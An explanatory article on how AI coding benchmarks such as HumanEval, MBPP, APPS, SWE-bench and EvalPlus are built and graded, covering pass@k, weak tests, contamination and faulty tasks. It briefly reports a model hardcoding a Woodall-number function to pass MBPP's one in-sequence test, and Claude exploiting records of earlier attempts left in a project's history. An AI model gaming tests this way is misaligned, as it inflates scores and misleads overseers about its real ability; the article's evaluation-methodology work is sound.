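# Benchmarks for AI coding systems, from HumanEval and MBPP to repository-level issue resolution

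## What a coding benchmark consists of

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers give to AI systems to measure how well they write or change code. Each task comes with a grader, which is nearly always a set of tests that a computer runs on the answer. A system's score is the share of tasks it gets right, and AI companies publish these scores when they release new models. In 2021 a typical task was to write a function of a few lines. By 2023 researchers were also asking systems to resolve bug reports from real projects with thousands of files. Grading changed much less and still consisted of running the code and checking whether the tests passed. The usefulness of a score therefore depends on how closely the tests and the text given to the system match what the person who wanted the code had in mind.

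### The parts of a task

Suppose a teacher wants the median of a list of marks, which is the middle value once they are in order. For 1, 3 and 5, the median is 3. The list 1, 3, 5, 7 has no single middle value, so she wants the usual textbook answer, 4, which is halfway between 3 and 5. Her *intent* is what she would accept as right, whether or not she wrote it down, and the request she types leaves some of it out.

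> Return the median of a list of numbers.

The *input specification* is everything the system receives about the task. In published benchmarks, it often includes the function's *signature* (its name and the inputs it takes), a *docstring* (a description in ordinary language inside the code) and a few worked examples. It can also include an entire project.

Two systems answer, each with a short program in the language Python.

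```
# Program A
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2

# Program B
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    return s[(len(s) - 1) // 2]
```

Both programs sort the numbers. Program A then checks whether the count is odd, and returns the middle number if it is or the average of the two middle numbers if it isn't. Program B skips this check and returns the smaller number when there are two in the middle.

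| Marks | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 3 |
| no marks at all | stops with an error | stops with an error |

The benchmark's maker has written one test, `assert median([1, 3, 5, 7]) == 4`, which halts with an error unless the program returns 4 for that list. Program A passes and program B fails. If the systems never receive this line, it is a *hidden test*.

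Most tasks also include a *reference solution*, an answer written by a person. Program A could be the one here. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends one for every task, because a known answer that passes shows that the task is solvable and the grader works. The last part of a benchmark is the score. For short functions, researchers usually report *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes all the tests.

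Published benchmarks follow this pattern closely. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) says that each task in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems from 2021, consists of a description, a reference solution and test cases. *TREAT* (2025) writes each problem as a triple (P, T, S), where P is the problem statement, T the tests and S the reference solutions. The teacher's intent affects the grade only as far as somebody has put it into P, T or S.

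Researchers used to score generated code by measuring how much its text overlapped with a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued against this practice because a great many different programs do the same thing. Text overlap can mislead in both directions. Replacing all of program A with a call to Python's built-in median function would give the right answer every time, with hardly a word in common. Deleting "- 1" from program A barely changes the text, but the program then returns 5 for the list 1, 3, 5, 7. Chen and colleagues proposed using tests to judge *functional correctness* instead, meaning whether the code behaves as required when it runs. They added that programmers judge one another's code in the same way.

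### Four things that can disagree

Intent, specification, tests and code are separate, and running the tests compares only the code with the tests. A computer can establish that program B fails the test, but a person has to judge whether the test is a fair reading of the teacher's sentence and whether the sentence fairly records what she wanted.

A specification may not capture what the user intends. The Python documentation's *statistics* page lists several functions for the median. For the list 1, 3, 5, 7, `median` returns 4.0, `median_low` returns 3 and `median_high` returns 5. The page recommends the low median when the answer should be one of the actual data points. A second teacher might type the same sentence because he wants to show the class the exam paper with the median mark. No pupil scored 4, so program B is right for him and program A is useless, but the test passes A and fails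 B.

The test is defensible because "median" has a conventional meaning, Python's default follows it, and most programmers who read the sentence would choose the average. This defence gets weaker as tests move away from convention. Suppose the benchmark also had a hidden test for an empty list. An exercise on the teaching site Invent with Python spells out the odd and even cases, then requires the answer `None`, Python's word for "no value", for an empty list. Python's built-in function stops with an error instead. Both choices are sensible, and nobody could tell from the teacher's sentence which one the hidden test would require. The exercise's line about empty lists also mistakenly names the function `mode()`, which belongs to the next exercise.

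The specification and tests can also contradict each other, as they do in task 47 of the copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The task is to write a function called `median`, and its docstring gives 15.0 as the median of the list -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20. In order, the two middle numbers are 6 and 10, so the median is 8.0, which is what the test requires for the same list. (Averaging 10 and 20, one place too far along, produces 15.) A system therefore has to ignore the docstring's example to pass.

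The reference solution for that task is an ordinary median function. It returns 8.0 and passes, so running it against the tests could not have exposed the error in the docstring. Checking a task therefore takes at least two steps. In *SciCodePile* (2026), a benchmark of scientific code, reviewers took a sample of tasks and checked separately whether the tests covered the main requirements in the prompt and whether the reference solution passed the tests unmodified.

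### From a function to a project

A *function* is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result, as `median` does. A *class* groups functions with the data they share. For example, a gradebook class might store a pupil's marks and have one function to add a mark and another to return the median. A *unit test* is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and checks the result.

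A *repository* is a project's folder, with all its files and the history of each. A *commit* is a recorded change to those files, and it also marks a version of the project that anyone can return to. Many projects keep their repositories on the website GitHub, whose glossary defines an *issue* as a suggested improvement, a task or a question about the repository. In benchmark research, an issue is usually a bug report or a feature request. A *patch* is the set of edited lines that makes up a change. A *pull request* is a proposal to apply such a change. The *maintainers*, who manage the repository, discuss it and then either reject it or *merge* it into the project.

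Say that program B is part of a school's grading software, and a user files this issue: "The median is wrong when the class has an even number of pupils. For 1, 3, 5, 7 I get 3." A volunteer opens a pull request that replaces program B with program A and adds the test that requires 4, and the maintainers merge it. SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real issues and pull requests, turns such a history into a task. The system receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must write its own patch.

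Two groups of tests then grade that patch, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. *FAIL_TO_PASS* tests, such as the one with 1, 3, 5, 7, fail before the reference fix and pass after it. They check that the patch fixes the reported problem. *PASS_TO_PASS* tests, such as a test that the median of 1, 3, 5 is 3, pass both before and after the reference fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if the patch passes both groups, and the *resolve rate* is the share of tasks resolved.

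The user in this example complained about getting 3 but didn't say what the answer should have been. A patch that returned the larger middle number, 5, would address the complaint but fail the hidden test. People write issues for maintainers who know the project and can ask questions, but a benchmark uses the same text as the entire problem statement.

### Models and agents

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. On a task such as `median`, it can write the function from the specification in one response, but it cannot run the code or look anything up. Anthropic's guide calls this a single-turn evaluation.

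That arrangement suits an issue in a large repository poorly, because the faulty lines may be in any of thousands of files. An *agent* works in steps, using software around the model called the *agent harness*, or scaffold. The harness lets the model read files, run commands and edit code, and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. On the grading software, an agent might search for the word "median", open the file, run the existing tests, change two lines and run the tests again. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the same sequence for real tasks, in which the model investigates and modifies the repository and unit tests then run on the result.

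An agent's score reflects both the model and the harness, which is the software around the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many of these benchmarks, holds that the harness affects results on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's ability does. Two published scores for the same model may therefore differ only because the harnesses differ.

The *evaluation harness* is a separate program that sets up the task, starts each attempt, runs the tests and adds up the grades. It also has to give every attempt a clean copy of the project. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records that earlier attempts had left in the project's history.

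### Contamination and grader errors

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, in which case its score overstates how well it can solve new problems. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this, because their model had trained on a large fraction of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to existing programming problems were easy to find. Once hand-written problems are published, however, they can also end up in the training data of later models.

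Text from HumanEval, including its faulty median task, very probably entered the training data of the coding assistant described in *Safurai 001* (2023), by whatever route. The paper includes a conversation in which a user asks how to find the median of a list in Python. The assistant explains the rule correctly, then works through the two example lists from HumanEval's task 47, in the same order. For the second list it gives 15.0, the same wrong answer as in HumanEval, although its own rule gives 8. The assistant is very unlikely to have made the same error on the same list independently.

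Most contamination leaves no such evidence. A common check is to search the training data for the benchmark's wording. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) searched for exact matches of the prompts, ignoring spaces. This method finds verbatim copies but misses reworded or translated tasks.

Graders make two kinds of error. A *grader false positive* is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. If the only test for the first teacher's task used the list 1, 3, 5, program B would pass, and she would get wrong medians for half her classes. A *grader false negative* is a correct solution that the grader rejects, as happens to program B when the second teacher wants the code. False positives raise a score and false negatives lower it, so the two can offset each other, and a believable score is weak evidence that the individual grades are right.

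In a 2026 audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI sorted faulty tasks into four groups, which the median task can illustrate. *Overly strict tests* require an implementation detail that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a helper function called `middle_pair`. An *underspecified prompt* omits behaviour that the hidden tests require and that a reader could not reasonably infer, such as returning `None` for an empty list. Both cause false negatives. *Low-coverage tests*, such as a suite with only odd-length lists, cause false positives. A *misleading prompt* points toward the wrong behaviour, as the 15.0 in HumanEval's median task does.

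Most disputes over individual tasks are about how much a reader can "reasonably infer". Anthropic suggests as a working standard that two experts in the field, judging separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. Its guide mentions an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

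### The order of events, 2021 to 2026

HumanEval and MBPP appeared in 2021 and made running the code the normal way to grade it. Over the next three years researchers added tests to those benchmarks, looked for leaked answers and wrote harder problems of the same size. In 2023 others began testing models on whole classes and on code that depends on the rest of its project, and that October SWE-bench introduced tasks based on real issues. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review SWE-bench tasks and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro followed in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using Verified, explained why in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, and then published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. That year researchers also began to grade patches by whether a project's maintainers would merge them.

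## HumanEval and MBPP, 2021

The strictest text comparison that researchers used before 2021 was exact match, which accepts only a program identical to the reference solution and so rejects nearly all working programs. For example, TransCoder is a 2020 system that translates functions between programming languages. According to *Summarize and Generate to Back-translate* (2022), 218 of the Python functions that TransCoder translated from Java gave the right outputs, but only 17 of those matched the reference exactly. In the other direction, 157 of the Java functions gave the right outputs and 6 of those matched.

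### Scores based on resemblance

A more forgiving and more popular measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It splits both texts into words and symbols, counts the short sequences they share (usually up to four items long), and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. A perfect copy scores 100. A translated sentence that shares most of its phrases with a good translation is usually decent, but in code one wrong symbol can ruin the result. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) describe a function that should return the mean of an array. A candidate that returns the variable x instead of y is useless, but its BLEU score is 95.47.

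Ren and colleagues tried to repair BLEU. Their CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four comparisons:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · keyword-weighted match + γ · syntax match + δ · data-flow match

The second term gives extra weight to the language's reserved words, such as `return`. The third compares the grammatical structure of the two programs and ignores names. The fourth compares where each variable gets its value, so it is the term that penalises returning x instead of y. In the paper's worked examples each weight is 0.25, which means that this term can take off at most 25 points. A correct program can lose more than half as much for naming a variable differently from the reference. (The paper prints two CodeBLEU scores for such a program, 83.97 and 88.04.)

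To check CodeBLEU, Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate outputs from 1 to 5. For Java written from a description, the ratings had a correlation of 0.977 with CodeBLEU and 0.967 with plain BLEU. These correlations compare the average scores of just four systems. They show that both measures can rank systems of very different quality, which is much easier than telling whether a particular program works. On a bug-fixing task, the weakest system had an average rating of 1.378, close to the worst possible, but its BLEU score was 90.35 because a function with its bug still in place looks almost the same as the repaired one.

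BLEU can also rank models in the wrong order. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) compared BLEU scores with test results on thousands of problems from coding websites. BLEU scores rose as problems got harder, although the models solved fewer of them. On the hardest problems, a small version of the language model GPT-2 had a BLEU score of 30.2 and the larger GPT-Neo had 29.3, but over the whole test set GPT-Neo solved 1.12% of the problems and GPT-2 solved 0.40%.

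Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for individual programs written by Codex, their code-writing model, and compared the programs that passed the tests with those that failed. In plots for four randomly chosen tasks, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, so BLEU did not reliably indicate correctness on those tasks. A program that fails a valid test must behave differently from the reference on at least one input, so the failing programs were wrong even if their text closely resembled the reference. Four tasks is a small sample, but the MBPP paper reached the same conclusion a month later with a different model and different problems.

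Researchers were already grading generated code by running it before HumanEval. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), the TransCoder paper, scored translations by "computational accuracy", the share that return the same outputs as the reference. An earlier dataset, SPoC, paired contest solutions with line-by-line descriptions in English. As *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) explains, researchers used SPoC to measure the share of problems each system solved within a fixed number of attempts, compiling and testing a program on each attempt. Chen and colleagues argued for extending this kind of grading to functions written from docstrings.

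Ren and colleagues objected to grading programs by running them because this requires a suitable set-up for each programming language, including compilers and enough computing power, while a text comparison works anywhere. The objection has merit, since grading HumanEval solutions first required building a secure environment.

### HumanEval

HumanEval appeared in July 2021 together with Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 problems by hand to keep them out of the training data, 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million GitHub repositories. Reusing existing problems would have risked overlap with that data, because more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

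Each entry in the dataset has five fields: an identifier, the prompt, a reference solution, the tests, and the name of the function that the tests call. The prompt contains the function's signature and docstring, usually with examples. In the task `truncate_number`, the system must return the decimal part of a number, and the docstring shows that 3.5 should give 0.5. The reference solution in the Hugging Face copy is one line, `return number % 1.0`. One of the three tests repeats the example. The other two use 1.33 and 123.456 and allow an error of up to a millionth, because computers store most decimals only approximately and a test for exact equality could reject a correct program.

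Prompts contain an average of 2.7 examples and tasks have an average of 7.7 tests, according to *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024). The examples therefore cover only some of what the tests check.

To grade an answer, the evaluation harness joins the prompt, the model's code and the tests into one program and runs it. A single failed test fails the whole task. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the published version of this harness, records each answer as "passed", "failed" or "timed out". Generated code can do damage, so Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, an environment that keeps a program from altering the host computer or reaching the network. In the public version, OpenAI disabled the line that executes the code so that users would have to read a safety warning before enabling it. OpenAI also warned that correct programs may fail on a computer short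 of memory, a grader false negative unrelated to the task.

### What one docstring settles

The Codex paper prints several tasks in full. In one of them, `add_elements`, the system receives a list of integers `arr` and a number `k`. It must return "the sum of the first k element that has at most two digits". There are two ways to read this:

```
# Reading 1: take the first k numbers, then add up the short ones
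def add_elements(arr, k):
    return sum(x for x in arr[:k] if len(str(x)) <= 2)

# Reading 2: find the short numbers, then add up the first k of them
def add_elements(arr, k):
    short = [x for x in arr if len(str(x)) <= 2]
    return sum(short[:k])
```

Only the docstring's single example shows which reading is correct. For the list 111, 21, 3, 4000, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and k = 4, it gives the answer as 24, which is 21 + 3 and matches Reading 1. Reading 2 would skip 111 and 4000 and add 21, 3, 5 and 6 to get 35.

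The docstring also guarantees that the list has between 1 and 100 numbers and that k is no larger than the list, so programs need not handle empty lists. It doesn't specify how to count the digits of negative numbers. The number -21 has two digits, but both programs above would leave it out because they count characters, including the minus sign. Of the eight Codex answers in the paper, the only one marked correct does the same. The hidden tests must therefore either contain no case where this matters or require programs to leave such numbers out. A program that counts digits properly would pass in the first case but fail in the second, even though the docstring doesn't mention this requirement.

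Researchers disagree about how common such gaps are. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) reports that a manual check of all 164 descriptions found none ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. This is too generous, because the median task described earlier is inconsistent, at least in the Hugging Face copy, where the docstring gives 15.0 and the test requires 8.0. The description of `add_elements`, as printed in 2021, also depends entirely on its example.

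The formatting is also untidy, but this seems to matter less than the wording. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, put all 164 prompts into three uniform layouts without changing the wording of the tasks, and had GPT-4o answer each one ten times. It did only slightly better than on the originals. When a second language model rewrote the docstrings, GPT-4o's pass rate dropped significantly. The rewriting was supposed to preserve the meaning, but it may have blurred details that the tests depended on.

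### Deriving pass@k

Some docstrings specify the required behavior almost completely. In the task `longest`, the function must return the longest string in a list, the first one if several tie, and `None` if the list is empty. The Codex paper shows eight answers, of which three are correct. The other five all violate the docstring. Three stop with an error on an empty list, one returns the last of the tied strings, and one sorts alphabetically and ignores length.

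Codex got three of eight answers right, so whether it "can" do this task depends on how many tries it gets. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n of answers per problem (200, for k up to 100), counted the number c that passed, and calculated the probability that at least one of k answers picked at random from the n would pass. This is less noisy than generating only k answers per problem and checking whether any of them works, which scores each problem as simply solved or unsolved.

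There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from n, where C(n, k) is the usual notation for that count. A choice contains no correct answer only if all k come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such choices. The share of choices with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. If fewer than k answers failed, every choice includes a success and the value is 1.

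Suppose a model writes 10 answers, 3 of them pass, and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five answers, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

The formula never draws the same answer twice, so each failure it draws raises the share of passing answers among those left. A simpler calculation assumes that each attempt fails with probability 0.7, since three of the ten answers passed, and gives 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.832 for five attempts. This is lower than the formula's result because it amounts to putting each answer back after drawing it, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

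The better estimate is 0.917 because the shortcut treats the success rate in the sample as the model's true rate. If the true rate were exactly 0.3, the true pass@5 would be 0.832. But the experimenter sees only the rate in a limited sample, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors do not cancel out in the shortcut. For example, suppose the true success rate is one half, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and the experimenter generates just two answers.

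| Answers that pass | Probability | Shortcut | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over many experiments | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The formula can be wrong in any one experiment but is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average, whereas the shortcut is too low on average. The answers in any particular group of k are all failures with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the true success rate. The formula averages over all groups of k answers, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, the true probability of at least one success.

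The shortcut's error shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some remained even when n was more than five times k. A laboratory using the shortcut could therefore raise its reported score just by generating more answers. No unbiased estimate exists when there are fewer than k answers, and OpenAI's harness omits the score in that case.

### What pass@1 and pass@100 mean to a user

Pass@1 estimates the success rate for a user who generates one program and uses it. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if at least one of a hundred programs passes the tests, so it reflects a user's success only if the user can always pick out a good one. Few users can, since someone with a complete set of tests would already have done much of the work of specifying the program.

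Chen and colleagues measured the effect of that perfect selection with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one answer per problem. When they generated 100 answers per problem and used the hidden tests to pick one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the answer to which the model assigned the highest average probability, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from the extra answers therefore depended on selecting with the hidden tests.

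Examples in the problem statement can make up for some of that. On APPS, Codex solved 4.14% of the introductory problems with a single attempt. Chen and colleagues also had it write 1,000 programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the three examples in the statement. A program picked at random from the rest was correct for 22.78% of the problems, close to the 25.02% for which at least one of the 1,000 programs was correct.

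Researchers also usually measure pass@1 and pass@100 at different *temperatures*. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of a hundred answers has to be right.

### MBPP

In August 2021, Google researchers published a second set of short Python problems, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Paid crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, each with a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. They were told to make each statement concrete enough for a person to turn into code without asking questions. The typical statement is one sentence long, and the median solution has five lines. In a sample of 100 problems,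 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists.

In the standard MBPP prompt, the model receives the sentence describing the task and all three tests, written as assertions like the one for `median` in the previous section. There are no hidden tests. Including the tests makes the specification more complete, but it also lets a program pass by handling only those three cases. One task is to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of the three assertions uses a number from the sequence, 383. The model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else.

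Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, wrong answers passed because the tests were too easy. Task 11 is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. For "banana" and the letter "a", the result should be "bnan". All of the best model's sampled answers deleted every occurrence, which would give "bnn", but they passed because no test string contained the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues wrote tougher tests for 50 problems to see how often this happened. The model solved 33 of them under the original tests and 29 under the tougher ones, so about one in eight apparent successes was false. Researchers later extended the test suites of both benchmarks on a much larger scale.

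Austin and colleagues also varied how many assertions the prompt included. With the function's name but no assertions, their largest model solved 43.2% of the problems. It solved 55.2% with one assertion, 59.0% with two and 58.4% with three. Presumably the first assertion helped most because it shows what kind of input to expect and what form the output should take, which a one-sentence problem description often leaves unclear.

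### Why MBPP needed editing

Some statements were ambiguous despite the instruction to be concrete. One reads "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle." For a grid two squares high and three wide, the answer is 6 if only the small squares count and 8 if the two larger ones also count. Other tasks passed a list and its length as separate arguments, which is unusual in Python, or silently converted a decimal to a whole number because the tests compared whole numbers. Austin and colleagues reviewed part of the dataset by hand, dropped some tasks and rewrote others. The resulting 426 tasks had a standard function signature, a statement unambiguous to a human and tests that matched the statement.

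They then compared the two versions on 100 problems that appeared in both. The edits had changed the text or tests of 71.

| Model size (parameters) | Solved, original version | Solved, edited version |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 45% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 61% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 79% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The largest model's score rose 16 points, although the model had not changed. It had previously failed nearly a fifth of the problems it now solved, at least partly because of how they were written.

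Clearer text accounts for only part of the gain, since the researchers had also repaired tests. They examined 38 problems that a model had solved in only one version. In 15 of these they had edited only the text, and in 11 of the 15 the new text added detail, such as specifying that a nested list should be flattened before summing. In another 7 they had changed only the tests, some of which had compared decimals for exact equality. The researchers had not edited 9 of the 38, so chance accounts for some of the differences.

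### APPS and contest problems

Hendrycks and colleagues released APPS in May 2021, before HumanEval and MBPP. It has 10,000 problems from coding sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, half for training and half for testing. The statements average 293 words, and the test problems average 21.2 tests each. The problems range in difficulty from counting the vowels in a string to the level of advanced student competitions. Contest statements are long and fairly complete because thousands of people must be able to solve the problem without asking for clarification. The hard part is usually finding the method. Austin and colleagues suspected that models did badly on contest problems because the statements disguise the underlying algorithm, and they designed MBPP to have plain, literal descriptions.

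The first APPS scores were so low that Hendrycks and colleagues reported a second measure, the average share of tests passed. GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but fully solved only 3.9% of them, and it solved no competition-level problems. GPT-3, a much larger model without special training on code, solved 3 of the 5,000 test problems.

Some APPS problems have only two or three tests. GPT-Neo passed 18 of these, and when Hendrycks and colleagues checked its solutions by hand, 9 were wrong. They reported a false positive rate of under 1% because they divided by all the problems with so few tests, including the hundreds that the model had failed. The 9 out of 18 is the relevant figure for judging whether a reported success is real. False positives matter more when scores are low, because a few of them can then make up a large part of the total.

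### The first scores

The table gives the first HumanEval results, which Chen and colleagues reported in 2021. The number after each model's name is its parameter count, in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex 12M | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| Codex 300M | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
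| Codex 2.5B | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex 12B | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 70.2% for the last figure.) GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on text that was about 8% GitHub code. Codex with 300 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-J with 6 billion, so training on code raised scores about as much as a twentyfold increase in size would. Codex's scores rose steadily with model size, but Chen and colleagues still expected a strong student who had taken an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than their largest model.

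On MBPP, the largest Google model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the problems, but Austin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 80 answers passed. Only about 17% of the individual answers passed, and that figure is the closest to pass@1 and so the fairer one to compare with the Codex score. For many of the solved problems, only one or two of the 80 answers passed. Each doubling of model size added about the same number of percentage points to the share of problems solved. Further training on only 374 MBPP problems added about ten points for most model sizes.

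Austin and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorised solutions. For 3.3% of the 974 problems, more than half the lines of the reference solution appeared together in a training document. That was too few problems for memorisation to explain the results. Contamination of HumanEval by later training data was a bigger problem.

### What the tasks leave out

HumanEval and MBPP measure whether a model can turn a short, mostly clear description into a few lines of self-contained code. *MHPP* (2024) classified 17.7% of HumanEval as needing only elementary skills such as string handling or arithmetic. It also has categories for problems that depend on common knowledge missing from the description and for problems with unstated boundary cases, where the model must partly guess what the author meant.

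Longer specifications were much harder for the models of 2021. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks by chaining together simple steps from a set of 13, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character. Each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. A good score on short functions therefore did not carry over to longer requests, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such steps can generally chain ten.

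Both benchmarks also give the model almost no existing code to work with, while real programmers usually add to existing code, some of it faulty. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues placed three solved examples before each HumanEval problem. Codex wrote worse code when those solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and explicitly telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The gap was wider for larger models. Their explanation was that Codex continues a text in the style of what came before, which is not always what the user wants.

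Tests also don't help in judging the specification itself. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write docstrings for existing code, they had to grade 1,640 of them by hand. They counted a docstring as correct if it "uniquely and accurately specifies the code body", and only 20.3% met that standard. A common failure was to omit an important detail, such as that the answer should have two decimal places, so a programmer could write a sensible function from the docstring and still fail the tests.

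Chen and colleagues automatically collected tens of thousands of problems for the extra training of Codex-S. They noted that an incomplete prompt could make the tests penalise a valid solution, so they had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved. This filter removes problems that are too vague to solve, but it also removes clear ones that are difficult, and it keeps a vague problem if any attempt happens to pass the tests.

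Asking the user would have been a more direct remedy, but neither benchmark's standard procedure allows this. Later studies found that real requests are often far less complete than a HumanEval docstring. Austin and colleagues tested something close to asking the user in a separate experiment, in which a person read the model's attempts and replied with short hints or clarifications. The model solved 30% of the problems without this help and 65% after four rounds.

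## Weak tests, leaked answers and harder function-level benchmarks, 2022 to 2024

In 2021 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per problem, and by 2023 GPT-4 solved 88.4%. Much of that rise reflected real improvement, but researchers also found that HumanEval's tests accepted many wrong programs and that solutions to some of its problems were in the models' training data. The problems were also narrow, so even a valid score was weak evidence of how well a model could write code that depends on outside libraries. HumanEval and MBPP no longer distinguished good models from better ones.

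### A wrong program that passes

HumanEval's task 58, `common`, is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show an answer from ChatGPT that works like this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
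```

The first line finds the shared elements and the second sorts them. The last line converts the sorted list to a set, apparently to remove duplicates, although none are left by then. A Python set doesn't keep its elements in sorted order, so this step can undo the sorting.

The program passes HumanEval's tests by luck. Python's standard implementation stores a very small set in a table with eight slots, and a positive whole number normally goes into the slot numbered by its remainder after division by 8. In one of the original tests, the shared elements are 2, 3 and 4, so they come out in order. Liu and colleagues added a test where the shared elements are 1, 6 and 8. The 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first, so the program returns 8, 1, 6.

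### How EvalPlus writes tests

Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find such cases automatically. A test consists of an input and its correct output. EvalPlus gets the output by running the reference solution, so it only has to generate inputs.

EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing inputs, then asks for difficult new ones. Three prompts produce about 30 inputs per task. Asking a large model for thousands more would have been slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes the rest by mutation, making small changes to existing inputs. It adds or subtracts 1 from a number, removes or repeats an item in a list, or cuts a piece out of a string. For example, [6, 8, 1] might become [6, 8, 2] or [6, 8, 8, 1]. Valid results go back into the pool for further changes. The target is 1,000 new inputs per task within an hour.

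Random changes soon produce inputs that the task's author never meant to cover, such as a negative length. If EvalPlus kept these inputs, a program that handled them sensibly but differently from the reference solution would fail. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote explicit conditions, such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of the 164 tasks, and EvalPlus discards inputs that break them. The conditions cover only the gaps that somebody noticed, so some of the new tests may still fail programs that follow a sensible reading of a vague docstring. Liu and colleagues suggested also including the conditions in the prompt.

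The method also depends on correct reference solutions, and 18 of HumanEval's were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten is supposed to check whether a date is valid, and contains these lines:

```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The author meant to reject invalid days in April, June, September and November. But Python groups `and` before `or`, so the code rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

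### What the extra tests changed

The new version, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task. Counted the same way, the original has 9.6, or 7.3 without the four tasks whose tests compare a program with the reference solution on a hundred or more random inputs. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved when it gave one answer per task with randomness turned off.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
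|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1 | 29.3 |

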